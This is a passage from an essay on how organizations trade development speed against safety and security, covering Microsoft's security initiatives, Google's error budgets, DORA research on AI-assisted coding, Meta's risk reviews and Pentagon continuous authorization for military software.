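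With one goal, performance rose to about 0.66. With two it reached only 0.58, and with eight it did not improve. At the start, a random change has about an even chance of helping any given goal, so it helps two unrelated goals about one time in four and eight about one time in 256. Managers who reject any change that sets back a goal therefore make almost no changes when they have many goals.

The researchers then tried pursuing a single goal, giving each department its own goals, and taking goals in turn, as Cyert and March had described. With either four or eight goals, all three methods beat pursuing all the goals at once. Splitting the goals among departments did best with eight goals, but it helped less when one department's decisions strongly affected another's. When the goals tended to conflict, pursuing only one hurt the others, and taking turns worked better, although average performance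 fell sharply at each switch.

These results depend on the assumption that managers can't weigh a gain on one goal against a loss on another. Ethiraj and Levinthal wrote that the problem would be trivial if managers could put everything on a single scale. They cited a good deal of psychology to support the assumption, but people can sometimes make the comparison, as with the casualty estimates for the drone update. The simulation therefore supports writing down how much delay is acceptable to avoid a fault. It also suggests that an institution that refuses to do so may have to choose between making no progress and quietly dropping a goal, and that under pressure it will probably drop one.

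### Microsoft's two attempts at a repair

Microsoft has tried twice to stop the measured goal from winning. On 15 January 2002, co-founder Bill Gates sent all staff a memo called "Trustworthy computing". When they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". According to the New York Times, as cited in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training. Microsoft also created the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security requirements for building software. A long-serving employee recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that other teams often complained the process was too Windows-centric.

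Gates had ranked security first and offered a recent change to the Outlook email program as a good example. The Register replied that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get that change. Measuring progress was a more lasting difficulty. *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), a guide on Schneier on Security to judging Microsoft's progress, noted that trustworthiness is harder to track than performance goals or lists of features.

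Two decades later, Microsoft failed at a task that has no visible result when done well. A signing key lets its holder create login tokens that Microsoft's systems accept as genuine, and cloud companies replace such keys regularly in case someone has stolen one. In 2021, after a large cloud outage, Microsoft stopped replacing some of its keys by hand, and it didn't finish building a system to replace them automatically. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, used a 2016 key that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. The group broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

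These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government had set up to investigate major cyber incidents. It found that the break-in was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", and that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked. It quoted Gates's 2002 rule and advised Microsoft's leaders to consider holding back new features until they had made substantial security improvements.

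Measurement probably played a part, alongside the culture and priorities that the board blamed. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but a key two years past its retirement date causes no trouble until someone steals it. The board concluded that the old key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had had an alert for aging keys.

In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, repeated Gates's rule in *Prioritizing security above all else* (Nadella, 2024), telling staff who faced a trade-off between security and another priority to "do security." He also newly tied some of senior leaders' pay to progress against security plans and milestones, and said security would count in hiring and rewards. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* described how Kathleen Hogan, then head of personnel, added a security priority to each employee's performance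 review.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Microsoft raised β₂ above zero. Nadella did not say by how much, and the amount matters. If the engineer in the example gets $15 for an hour of shipping and $5 for an hour of checks, they spend 10 hours a week on checks, half as many as with equal bonuses.

### What Microsoft has reported since

By April 2025 Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the effort, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) put the number of objectives at 28. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the other ten are in a lower category.

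Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) also gives more detailed figures. Phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97 percent of user-device combinations at the company. Microsoft has shut down 1.4 million unused apps, and default settings stop 83 percent of its software pipelines from fetching code packages from unapproved sources.

These are Microsoft's own figures, and its record on self-reporting is mixed. In September 2023 the company published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It soon realized it had no evidence for part of the explanation, but did not correct it until six months later, after the Cyber Safety Review Board had pressed the company repeatedly.

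The figures also don't show whether security has prevailed over other goals, since few people object to removing an unused app. The blocked pipelines are better evidence, since they presumably inconvenience some developers every day. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* scoffed at the company's claim to the largest security effort in history, because Microsoft had not halted development of its main products as it did in 2002, though the writer thought the company seemed sincere. A month's halt is not necessarily better than years of steady work, but outsiders can at least see that the company sacrificed something.

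The board will not check any of this, because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of other advisory committees at the Department of Homeland Security. At the time, the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

### Box-ticking

One objection to tying pay to safety is that people will meet the target without improving safety. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticized researchers who took Kerr's lesson too far by treating measurement and pay as enough to produce the behavior an organization wants. Hogan seems to have expected the objection, since she told staff that the new priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". But Microsoft's report that more than 99 percent of full-time staff completed its mandatory Trust Code training measures only course completion.

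Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for people who manipulate the measure, and mentioned a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. The engineer can do something similar without breaking any rule. Suppose the employer pays $15 for each unit of shipping and $15 for each completed check, up to 20 checks a week, and a careful check takes an hour but a hasty one takes 15 minutes. The engineer can finish 20 hasty checks in five hours and spend the other 35 shipping. A $15 bonus for shipping alone would lead to the same split, but now the employer pays $300 more and has a report that lists all 20 checks as completed.

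Some measures are harder to fake than others. Nobody can reach 99.97 percent on secure sign-in by rushing, because each device either has the protection or doesn't. But even a measure that is hard to fake covers only the dangers someone thought of. The hackers of 2023 forged login tokens, so better sign-in would not have stopped them.

The alert that did catch the intruders came from a customer. Staff at the State Department had written it to detect unusual access to mailboxes, and called it Big Yellow Taxi. It had raised false alarms before, but they investigated anyway and then called Microsoft. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium license. The people running it had no shipping target and a strong reason to want to know about a break-in.

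Microsoft now runs an AI system that searches its cloud services for weaknesses, and its security engineers have confirmed more than 90 percent of the findings. This means false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses the system misses. Bonuses could also distort the number of weaknesses found, because a team that loses money for each one in its product will want fewer searches. An employer would do better to reward people for finding weaknesses and fixing them quickly. Where nobody can find a measure of safety that is hard to fake, Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice still applies, and the employer should cut the bonus for shipping.

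## Error budgets and the "move fast" companies

Google's engineers built the error budget around one easily measured kind of failure, a service that doesn't respond. Developers can release what they like until the service has used up its allowed failures for the period.

Ben Treynor Sloss founded the teams of site reliability engineers (SREs) that keep Google's services running. He started from the view that 100 percent is the wrong reliability target for almost anything, according to Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains why. Someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time can't tell a service that is 99.99 percent reliable from one that is 99.999 percent reliable. That last improvement can cost 100 times as much as the one before, and it takes engineers away from new features.

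### How a freeze works

Suppose a product manager sets a target for a service to work 99.9 percent of the time over any 30 days. The service may then be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in that period. Monitoring software adds up the outages, and developers may release new versions only while the total stays within that limit.

| Day | What happens | Minutes down | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
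| 1 | Window opens with no recent outages | 0 | 43.2 |
| 3 | A bad release takes the service down | 30 | 13.2 |
| 17 | A second bad release; the freeze begins | 15 | −1.8 |
| 33 | The first outage is now too old to count; releases resume | 0 | 28.2 |

At a target of 99.99 percent, the budget would be about 4 minutes, and the first outage would have stopped releases. At 99 percent, it would be 432 minutes, and neither outage would have stopped them. The target is therefore a written statement of how much unreliability the company will accept in return for speed. The Pentagon's 2022 plans contained no such statement.

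Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because its services rarely go down everywhere at once. A service with a 99.99 percent target that handles 2.5 million requests a day may fail on 250 of them. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower availability target than its business products because YouTube needed new features quickly.

Google treats a service's reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A team that stays far above it is missing chances to add features.

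### Why developers start asking for tests

Google judges its developers largely on speed and its site reliability engineers (SREs) on reliability, so the two groups have reason to disagree about how much testing is enough. Google admits that without a shared number, the decision may only reflect who negotiates better.

The budget gives developers their own reason to test. On day 16 in the example, 13.2 minutes remain. Suppose the next release has a one-in-five chance of causing a 15-minute outage, which would mean a 16-day freeze. The expected loss is 3.2 days of shipping. A day of testing that halved the risk would save 1.6 days on average, so even a developer who cares only about shipping should run the tests. On day 1 the same outage would not have caused a freeze, so skipping the tests might have been reasonable. Day 16 is the case in the incentive model where safety work helps people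 ship.

This works only if the SREs can stop a launch, as Google acknowledges. Google Cloud describes one version of the policy in which SREs first receive automatic alerts, then ask the developers for help, and block releases if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort. Teams can also slow their releases or undo recent ones as the budget runs low.

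*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), written for an invented mobile game, shows how people can get around a freeze. The freeze halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most serious emergencies, but the team may keep building features if a company-wide network problem caused the outage or if the monitoring counted errors that affected no users. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what to do next. Teams can also loosen the target, an option Google mentions for those that have trouble launching.

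Each exception is sensible, but a team with a deadline can argue that one applies. Loosening the target is probably the most honest way to avoid a freeze, because everyone can see the lower number. It's hard to tell from outside how often a freeze has held when a senior executive opposed it. Thurgood's game is fictional, and Google Cloud's worked scenarios are hypothetical.

### Are fast teams also stable?

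Error budgets are based on the assumption that releases put reliability at risk. Thurgood attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes. Yet the best-known research on software teams found that the teams that release most often also have fewer failures per release.

That research comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a program that joined Google Cloud in 2018. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, its founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that the best teams deployed code 46 times as often as the worst, and that their changes were a fifth as likely to fail. One explanation is that frequent releases are small, so when something breaks there is less to search through and less to undo.

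DORA measures this with a survey. Respondents say, for their main application, how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of deployments need immediate repair, and how long recovery takes. They choose from ranges, such as "less than one hour" or "more than six months". DORA later added a fifth measure, the share of deployments made only to fix an incident.

Such data can't show that releasing more often makes software more stable. A team with good automated tests, or a product that is easier to run, may do well on both. Respondents also estimate their own results, so someone proud of their team may rate it highly on everything.

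DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) nevertheless calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. It sorted nearly 5,000 respondents into seven groups. Two of these, with about 40 percent of respondents, were both fast and stable. This shows that a team can be both, but not that any given team can speed up without losing stability. Another 15 percent were in a stable, slower group with little burnout. Porter's argument about factories would also explain these results, because the fast, stable teams may have removed their wasted effort and now face the trade-off. DORA's example of "speed without stability" is also odd, because the report describes that group as having low throughput.

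### When AI writes the code

In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in throughput, the rate at which changes reach users, and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. In 2025, heavier AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, DORA's leader, wrote in his summary of the year that the gain in throughput often came "at the cost of stability" (Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*). That is hard to reconcile with calling the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. He told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability "kind of comes second".

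DORA found no evidence that AI adoption reduced the harm that instability usually does. Unstable teams still had worse products and more burnout. This counts against the argument that instability is acceptable because teams using AI can repair faults so fast that users hardly notice. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, so these unwelcome results are somewhat more believable.

Self-reports about AI need particular caution. DORA cites an experiment by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19 percent, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20 percent more efficient. The 2025 survey is also dated, because 61 percent of respondents had never used largely unsupervised AI agents when it closed in July 2025.

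DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to calculating financial returns, not a new survey. In it, DORA warns companies to expect an early dip in productivity, partly because of the time developers spend checking generated code, which DORA calls the verification tax. The blogger 7ynk3r writes in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) that in DORA's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent after a team adopts AI.

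That sounds small, but the number of changes may rise too. A team that makes 100 releases a month with a 5 percent failure rate has 5 failures. If AI lets it make 200 releases with a 6 percent failure rate, it has 12. At four minutes of downtime per failure, total downtime rises from 20 minutes to 48, which exceeds the 43.2 minutes allowed in the example. An error budget reveals this because it measures total downtime, whereas a manager watching only the failure rate might not worry.

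Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, so the company reviewed its reliability controls and changed how it tests, monitors and undoes releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). CircleCI, which sells tools for automated testing and release, analyzed 28 million automated workflows instead of surveying people. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, report that activity rose 59 percent on average, with almost all of the gain at the top teams, and that fewer teams were turning that activity into software that reached customers. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) suggests that the industry sped up the wrong step. If writing code never held releases back, writing it faster mostly lengthens the queue for review.

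### Facebook fixes its infrastructure

Facebook also argued against perfect reliability. Its motto was "Move fast and break things," and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in his 2012 letter to investors that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." Google's error budget rule also accepts some failures, but it specifies when a team has broken too much.

At a developers' conference in April 2014, Zuckerberg replaced the motto with "move fast with stable infrastructure". He said that stopping to fix bugs had been slowing the company down. Facebook promised outside developers that its core programming interfaces would stay stable for two years and that it would fix major bugs within 48 hours, both of which developers could check.

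At the same conference, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to data about users' friends. This was a gain for privacy, but existing apps got a year to adjust. That let an app run by a Cambridge University researcher keep collecting friends' data, which went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The grace period spared developers from having their apps break overnight, but the people whose data the apps collected had no say in it.

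In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The new settlement also required stricter privacy controls and independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

### Safety changes and engagement

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and the authorities. Some concerned a 2018 change to the news feed that promoted posts likely to draw comments and reshares, which Facebook measured as "meaningful social interactions". The company's researchers warned that the change also rewarded outrage and misinformation.

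Staff proposed removing the extra weight that the system gave to posts it predicted long chains of people would reshare, and Facebook did so for posts about politics and health. But according to the Journal, an employee wrote in April 2020, after a meeting with Zuckerberg, that the company wouldn't extend the change if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric.

That works as a tie-break rule. A safety change could go ahead as long as it reduced engagement only slightly, so a limit protected engagement, much as an error budget protects uptime. The documents don't describe a similar limit on outrage that would have forced the company to act whatever the consequences.

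Zuckerberg replied in October 2021 that it was "just not true" that Facebook put profit over safety. He pointed out that the 2018 change had shown people fewer viral videos even though the company knew they would spend less time on Facebook, and that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. The company also said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016. Showing fewer viral videos is a fair example of Facebook giving up something it wanted. The spending shows effort, but it doesn't show whether anyone could stop a harmful change.

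### Risk reviews by questionnaire

Meta, formerly Facebook, closed its responsible innovation team in September 2022, after its shares had lost more than half their value that year (Taylor, 2022). It still had staff who reviewed new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. These reviewers had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users.

In 2025 Meta changed that default. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team now fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the required fixes. The team itself then confirms that it has made them. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but the product team generally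 decides which ones. Earlier that year, as EMARKETER noted, The Information had reported that privacy staff might lose the power to delay launches, which they need to enforce safeguards.

Zvika Krieger, who led Meta's responsible innovation team until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that privacy is "not what they are primarily evaluated on". Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

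Meta disputes this account. It told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview reported by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He explained that people write rules in advance, for instance on how a new product must delete data, and software applies them so that nobody has to remember them. He said anything the rules don't cover goes to a person.

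The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests, since Sherman confirmed both the questionnaire and the instant decision. Applying a deletion rule automatically is probably better than relying on a tired reviewer's memory. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, also told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work, though she wanted people to check it. It is still unclear how a risky project reaches a human reviewer if the team filling in the form doesn't see the risk or doesn't want to see it.

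The internal documents also show Meta considering automated reviews for AI safety and risks to young people, which aren't obviously low-risk areas. Decisions about users in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, so the European law that requires companies to police their platforms more strictly may have preserved a slower process there.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had given "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" (The Week (2025), *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*). By March 2026, AI was at the core of Meta's risk reviews. It found the relevant legal requirements, filled in documents and looked for problems during development, and Protti wrote that it strengthened experts' decisions (Protti (2026), *How AI Is Ushering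 in the Next Era of Risk Review*). Critics at the privacy group EPIC had argued that AI wasn't suited to the task (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*).

Meta could settle much of this by publishing its audit findings, and could add a rule like Google's. For example, it could bring back human review if audits showed that more than one in 100 automated decisions were wrong. To be 95 percent confident that it was within that limit, it would need to audit about 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If it audited only 100 and found none, the true error rate could still be nearly 3 percent.

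### Outages were counted

The 2014 change may have protected Facebook's uptime but not its users because the company counted outages and not harm. Two events in October 2021 illustrate the difference. On 4 October, a faulty command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours, more than the downtime a 99.9 percent target allows in eight months. People noticed within minutes. The next day, Haugen testified to the Senate about a feed change made more than three years earlier.

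Courts have taken even longer to assess some of the harm. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about its investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The next month a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The penalty was for false statements more than for the harm itself, and it came 12 years after the change of motto. Whoever approves a release can expect to have changed jobs before a penalty like this is imposed.

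Facebook did measure at least one harm, by its own definition. From late 2020 it published an estimate of how often people saw hate speech, which began at 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, almost exactly the failure rate that a 99.9 percent target allows. But it didn't publish a limit on that number, or a rule for stopping new features when the number rose.

Outages also cost Facebook advertising revenue, so it shares its users' interest in preventing them. Reducing the reach of enraging posts, by contrast, could lower engagement. Better measurement would have made the harm harder to ignore, but reducing it would still have meant accepting less engagement.

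People also disagree about what protecting users means, but rarely about whether a website is down. In 2026 Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with 52 state attorneys general. The digital rights group EFF called it bad for all users and especially for teenagers (Greene 2026, *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*). Two months later, nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for further protections for minors (Law360, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*).

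Oversight of the 2019 privacy settlement is also unsettled. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer argued that only a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over it (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

### An error budget for AI

An error budget could work for some uses of AI. If a company uses a chatbot to handle refunds, it can count the wrong ones, customers will report many of them within days, and the company can pay the money back. The company could set a limit on wrong refunds and stop updating the chatbot whenever they exceed it.

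Other failures are harder to count. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine has still answered promptly, so the monitoring system records a success. A company can have people or another AI model grade a sample of answers, but then the error budget depends on how accurate the grader is. If 1.6 percent of answers are bad and the grader misses half of them, the measured failure rate is 0.8 percent, and releases continue under a 1 percent limit.

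An error budget can miss rare failures because they take too long to appear. Suppose the army in the drone example accepts one attack on a friendly aircraft per 10,000 missions, but the update causes one per 1,000. A unit that flies 100 missions a month still has about a 55 percent chance of going six months without such an attack. Meanwhile the budget looks untouched, so the rule lets the commander keep releasing updates.

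Some harm can't be undone. AI companies have withdrawn faulty model updates, but they can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from the claim that 100 percent is the wrong reliability target. Google makes a similar exception for privacy, using the example of a contacts app that fails to load some profile pictures, which is an ordinary fault. If the app showed one user's private contacts to another, Google would consider taking the whole service down, even if both faults produced the same number of errors. An AI company would need a list of failures that stop the service at once, however much of its error budget remains.

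A freeze also works best when new releases cause most of the trouble. If someone discovers how to misuse a year-old model, freezing updates would leave that model in service. The company would have to restrict the model or switch it off, which customers would notice much sooner than a delayed update.

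## Continuous authorization in the military software factories

Google's developers can release software without anyone's signature while their error budget lasts, but a senior official must sign an authorization to operate (ATO) before a US military system can run. Pentagon reformers have spent much of the past decade looking for a way to keep the official's judgment without holding up every release. Their main answer is continuous authorization, or cATO.

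### How an official approves a system

Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an approval process with seven steps.

| Step | What people do | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Prepare | Each organization sets its own rules and templates | Outsiders often can't open the portals that hold them |
| 1. Categorize | The program decides how sensitive its data is | People interpret the categories differently |
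| 2. Select controls | The program picks security requirements from a catalog of more than 1,000 | Several hundred usually apply, and officials rarely explain which matter most |
| 3. Implement | Engineers install the protections and collect evidence | Staff upload much of the evidence by hand |
| 4. Assess | Assessors read documents, interview staff and check settings | They may not know the technology |
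| 5. Authorize | The official accepts the risk or sends the package back | One official may have hundreds of systems |
| 6. Monitor | The program tracks changes and threats for the life of the system | Few programs do this consistently |

Before any of this, the program has to find an official with the right authority and time to take on the work. No central directory of these officials exists, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of them. Some programs shop around, which favors officials known for asking for less.

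A first ATO takes between 6 and 36 months and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million, according to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025). Much of that time does not improve security. A cybersecurity firm that reviewed 20 of its own projects found that more than half had lost time waiting for credentials or portal access.

Other delays come from a deliberate choice. The Pentagon separates the officials who accept security risk from the people who buy systems, so that managers of a late program can't overrule those officials. But the officials answer for breaches and not for delays, so refusing or asking for another document is safer for them than signing. When speed and responsibility conflict, the software waits by default until the official signs.

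This should favor security, but in practice it favors tidy paperwork, because officials with long queues judge a program partly by whether its package looks complete. Carroll reports that assessors routinely ask cloud-based programs for paperwork on physical hardware they don't have. Few assessors have the expertise to evaluate an AI model.

### A picture of one moment

An authorization to operate (ATO) covers the system as the assessors saw it. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called this "a snapshot in time" and asked why the department would apply it to software, which changes with every patch. An ATO can last up to three years. The department has formally required continuous monitoring since 2014, but most officials still review a system again only when its ATO expires.

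Suppose the army's drone-spotting software has an ATO, the enemy changes its radio signals every four weeks, and the official's staff need eight weeks to review a significant change. Every update will then be two changes out of date when it arrives. Nobody has defined "significant" precisely, so the programmers may decide that their change isn't significant, release it without review, and deal with any objections afterward.

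The snapshot also works badly as a security measure. If researchers discover a flaw in a common component a week after the signature, the ATO remains valid even though the software is vulnerable. Repairing the flaw changes the software, so the repair may have to wait for review.

Still, the official has a reason to be strict on the day of signing, since the ATO is the official's only leverage. In Carroll's worked example, a program manager asks for approval once the most important controls are in place, and the official insists on all of them, fearing that the program will never do the rest. That fear is reasonable because program managers are judged on delivery.

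### Approving the pipeline

The alternative is to approve how a team builds software instead of each version it produces. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, adopted this approach in 2018. Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023) traces the approach to an Air Force memo of 18 April 2018 on ongoing authorization for agile software, which teams release in small, frequent steps.

The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) set department-wide rules that require a program to monitor its security controls continuously, actively defend itself against attackers, and follow an approved design for DevSecOps. DevSecOps combines development, security and operations in one team with heavily automated checks. The department's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* later specified the evidence a program must show.

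Here is roughly how an update to the drone software would travel through such a system:

1. A programmer submits the change, and automated tools scan the code and its components for known weaknesses. A "control gate" blocks a version that fails.
2. The components come from a stock that security engineers have already hardened. The department's store, Iron Bank, holds more than 1,200 such packages, about 800 of them open-source.
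3. The pipeline records every component in a software bill of materials, so that when someone discovers a flaw in one of them, the team can look up which products contain it.
4. After release, live data on the system's security goes to a dashboard that the authorizing official can see. Software shuts down any part that misbehaves.
5. A cyber defense team watches for intruders and must be able to respond in real time or close to it. Scanning and patching alone don't meet the standard.
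6. Qualified outsiders try to break in within 90 days, and again every year.

A cATO has no expiry date. If monitoring turns up a problem beyond agreed limits, the defense team or the assessors can start a review, and the chief information security officer may withdraw the cATO. The program then goes back to its ordinary ATO.

Under a cATO, an update goes out unless a gate or an official stops it, instead of waiting for approval as it would under an ATO. The official can still refuse, but has to act against a program that is already delivering. However, withdrawing a cATO only slows the software's updates and leaves it running, so an official may be more willing to do that than to switch a system off.

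Some programs can also meet most of their security requirements through a shared platform, such as the Air Force's Platform One. Carroll estimates that such a platform can satisfy more than 80 percent of the required controls for software designed to run on it, so a program with 400 controls would have to handle fewer than 80 itself.

Continuous authorization has two important limits. First, a factory can apply only if it already has an ATO with no serious findings. Carroll points out that continuous authorization speeds up updates but doesn't help a company seeking its first approval, and that it poorly suits drones and other equipment that operates outside the cloud. Second, the checks are about security. An update that misidentifies friendly aircraft as hostile could pass every scan. Finding that fault takes an operational test, in which ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions.

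### The claim that security and speed come together

The Department of Defense's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025) describes security, efficiency and speed as paramount and calls DevSecOps a way "to achieve these objectives simultaneously". By then the department had more than 50 software factories, which combine people, tools and automated processes to deliver software continuously.

The best argument for the claim is that faster teams can patch flaws sooner. An attacker who learns of a flaw can exploit it until the patch arrives, so a team that can ship in a day is safer than one that needs two months, even if both write equally good code. Speed helps less with a flaw that no scanner recognizes, and if an intruder got control of a fast pipeline, it would spread malicious code as quickly as a patch. The department's criteria therefore require teams to monitor the pipeline as well as the product.

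The department's evidence is mostly about speed. It reports that about 78 programs had adopted a purchasing route designed for software, and that 75 percent of those were delivering in less than six months. It also cites a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding that 75 to 80 percent of the 40 major programs it monitors had adopted modern development methods, and that almost half of those delivered software in less than four months. The GAO, however, subtitled its 2024 assessment *DoD Is Not Yet Well-Positioned to Field Systems with Speed*.

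The department said that factories with early forms of continuous authorization (cATO) were spotting attacks on the software supply chain faster than traditional programs, but it gave no figures. It did not require factories to provide metrics on whether cATO works. It listed some that would interest it, such as the average time to patch a serious flaw, but not how often officials had withdrawn a cATO. To support rapid delivery in general, it cited industry, which it said had "demonstrated the value" of the practice.

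The department's showcase is a system that tracks military applicants through enlistment. Two conventional attempts to replace the 1990s software had failed. For the third, commanders gave the project's leader, Matt Lince, "51 percent authority", so that no single person could veto a decision. The team released a deliberately incomplete version and improved it every two weeks until users accepted it.

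This is one of the few written tie-break rules in the program, and it seems to have worked. It also took away everyone else's power to refuse. That is reasonable when a fault means that a recruiter has to enter a form twice, but it is harder to justify for Kessel Run, which was building software for air war.

### Kessel Run's speed

The Air Force set up Kessel Run in 2017, mainly to modernize the software in air operations centers, where hundreds or thousands of staff choose targets, assign aircraft and direct an air campaign. The Air Force had already canceled an earlier attempt to modernize it. The new unit put military coders next to experienced contractors in a shared office in downtown Boston and banned uniforms, partly for security and partly so that junior people would argue with senior ones.

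Ken Kato, one of Kessel Run's first hires, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that defense organizations typically take as long as three years to buy and deploy software, and that Kessel Run could do it in three months (*USAF's Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots 'Back to the Future'*). Kato was an insider comparing Kessel Run's normal time with the slow end of everyone else's, but even a much smaller gap would matter to the people waiting for the software.

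The unit's best-known success came in August 2021, when the Taliban took over Afghanistan and Kessel Run rapidly expanded Slapshot, a mission planning app, to support the evacuation of more than 123,000 people. Brian Beachkofski, who led the unit at the time, cites this as proof that the unit delivered when it counted most. It's impossible to tell how many of those people would have got out without the app. But planners had to schedule far more flights than usual at very short notice, and a team that needed months to change its software could not have helped them.

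In August 2020 the Air Force's operational testers had also carried out an adversarial assessment of Kessel Run, in which they played the part of attackers. *FY20 Air Force Programs*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, reports that they found risks to the unit's mission "as well as disciplined defensive capabilities". The testers worked remotely because of COVID-19 and were limited in the data they could collect and the threats they could imitate, so DOT&E asked for more tests.

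The result counts in the factory's favor because the testers were outsiders looking for weaknesses and still found good defenses. But the test covered the factory, not the software in use at an operations center.

### Fielded but not tested

Kessel Run's software for the centers is part of Block 20, a set of upgrades the Air Force plans to use to modernize or replace the existing system, Increment 10.1. In October 2021 the Air Force moved both onto the department's software purchasing route. That route requires a program to have a test strategy approved by the independent test office before it enters the execution phase, but the Air Force let Block 20 enter without one.

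Three years later, DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* entry for fiscal 2024 reported that:

- the Air Force had fielded Block 20 capabilities at numerous sites;
- nobody had conducted a dedicated operational test on any version of it;
- there was still no approved test strategy;
- the office had too little data to judge whether the software could survive a cyberattack.

Testers staged attacks on the older system at a center that also had Block 20, but operational constraints and system administrators' decisions kept them from testing Block 20.

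The Air Force said the software was not ready for operational tests, which it planned to start once Block 20 was mature enough to carry out a center's mission "across the entire spectrum of conflict". This reasoning has some merit, since a formal test of half-built software would probably show little except that it was unfinished, and would take up scarce testers and busy operators. Users were giving feedback on each release, and military testers had watched the software in two usability assessments and a major exercise. The test office accepted that frequent observation might be enough to follow the program's progress.

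The Air Force judged whether Block 20 was "mature" by asking whether it could replace the old system in every kind of war, and it plainly could not. Staff at the centers have a narrower question, whether they can rely on the parts they already have. The office proposed a yearly test that would address this at a single site with both systems. Since its 2022 annual report, it had also been asking for a roadmap showing when each capability would be ready for testing. Without one, the Air Force could postpone the test for as long as it kept improving the software.

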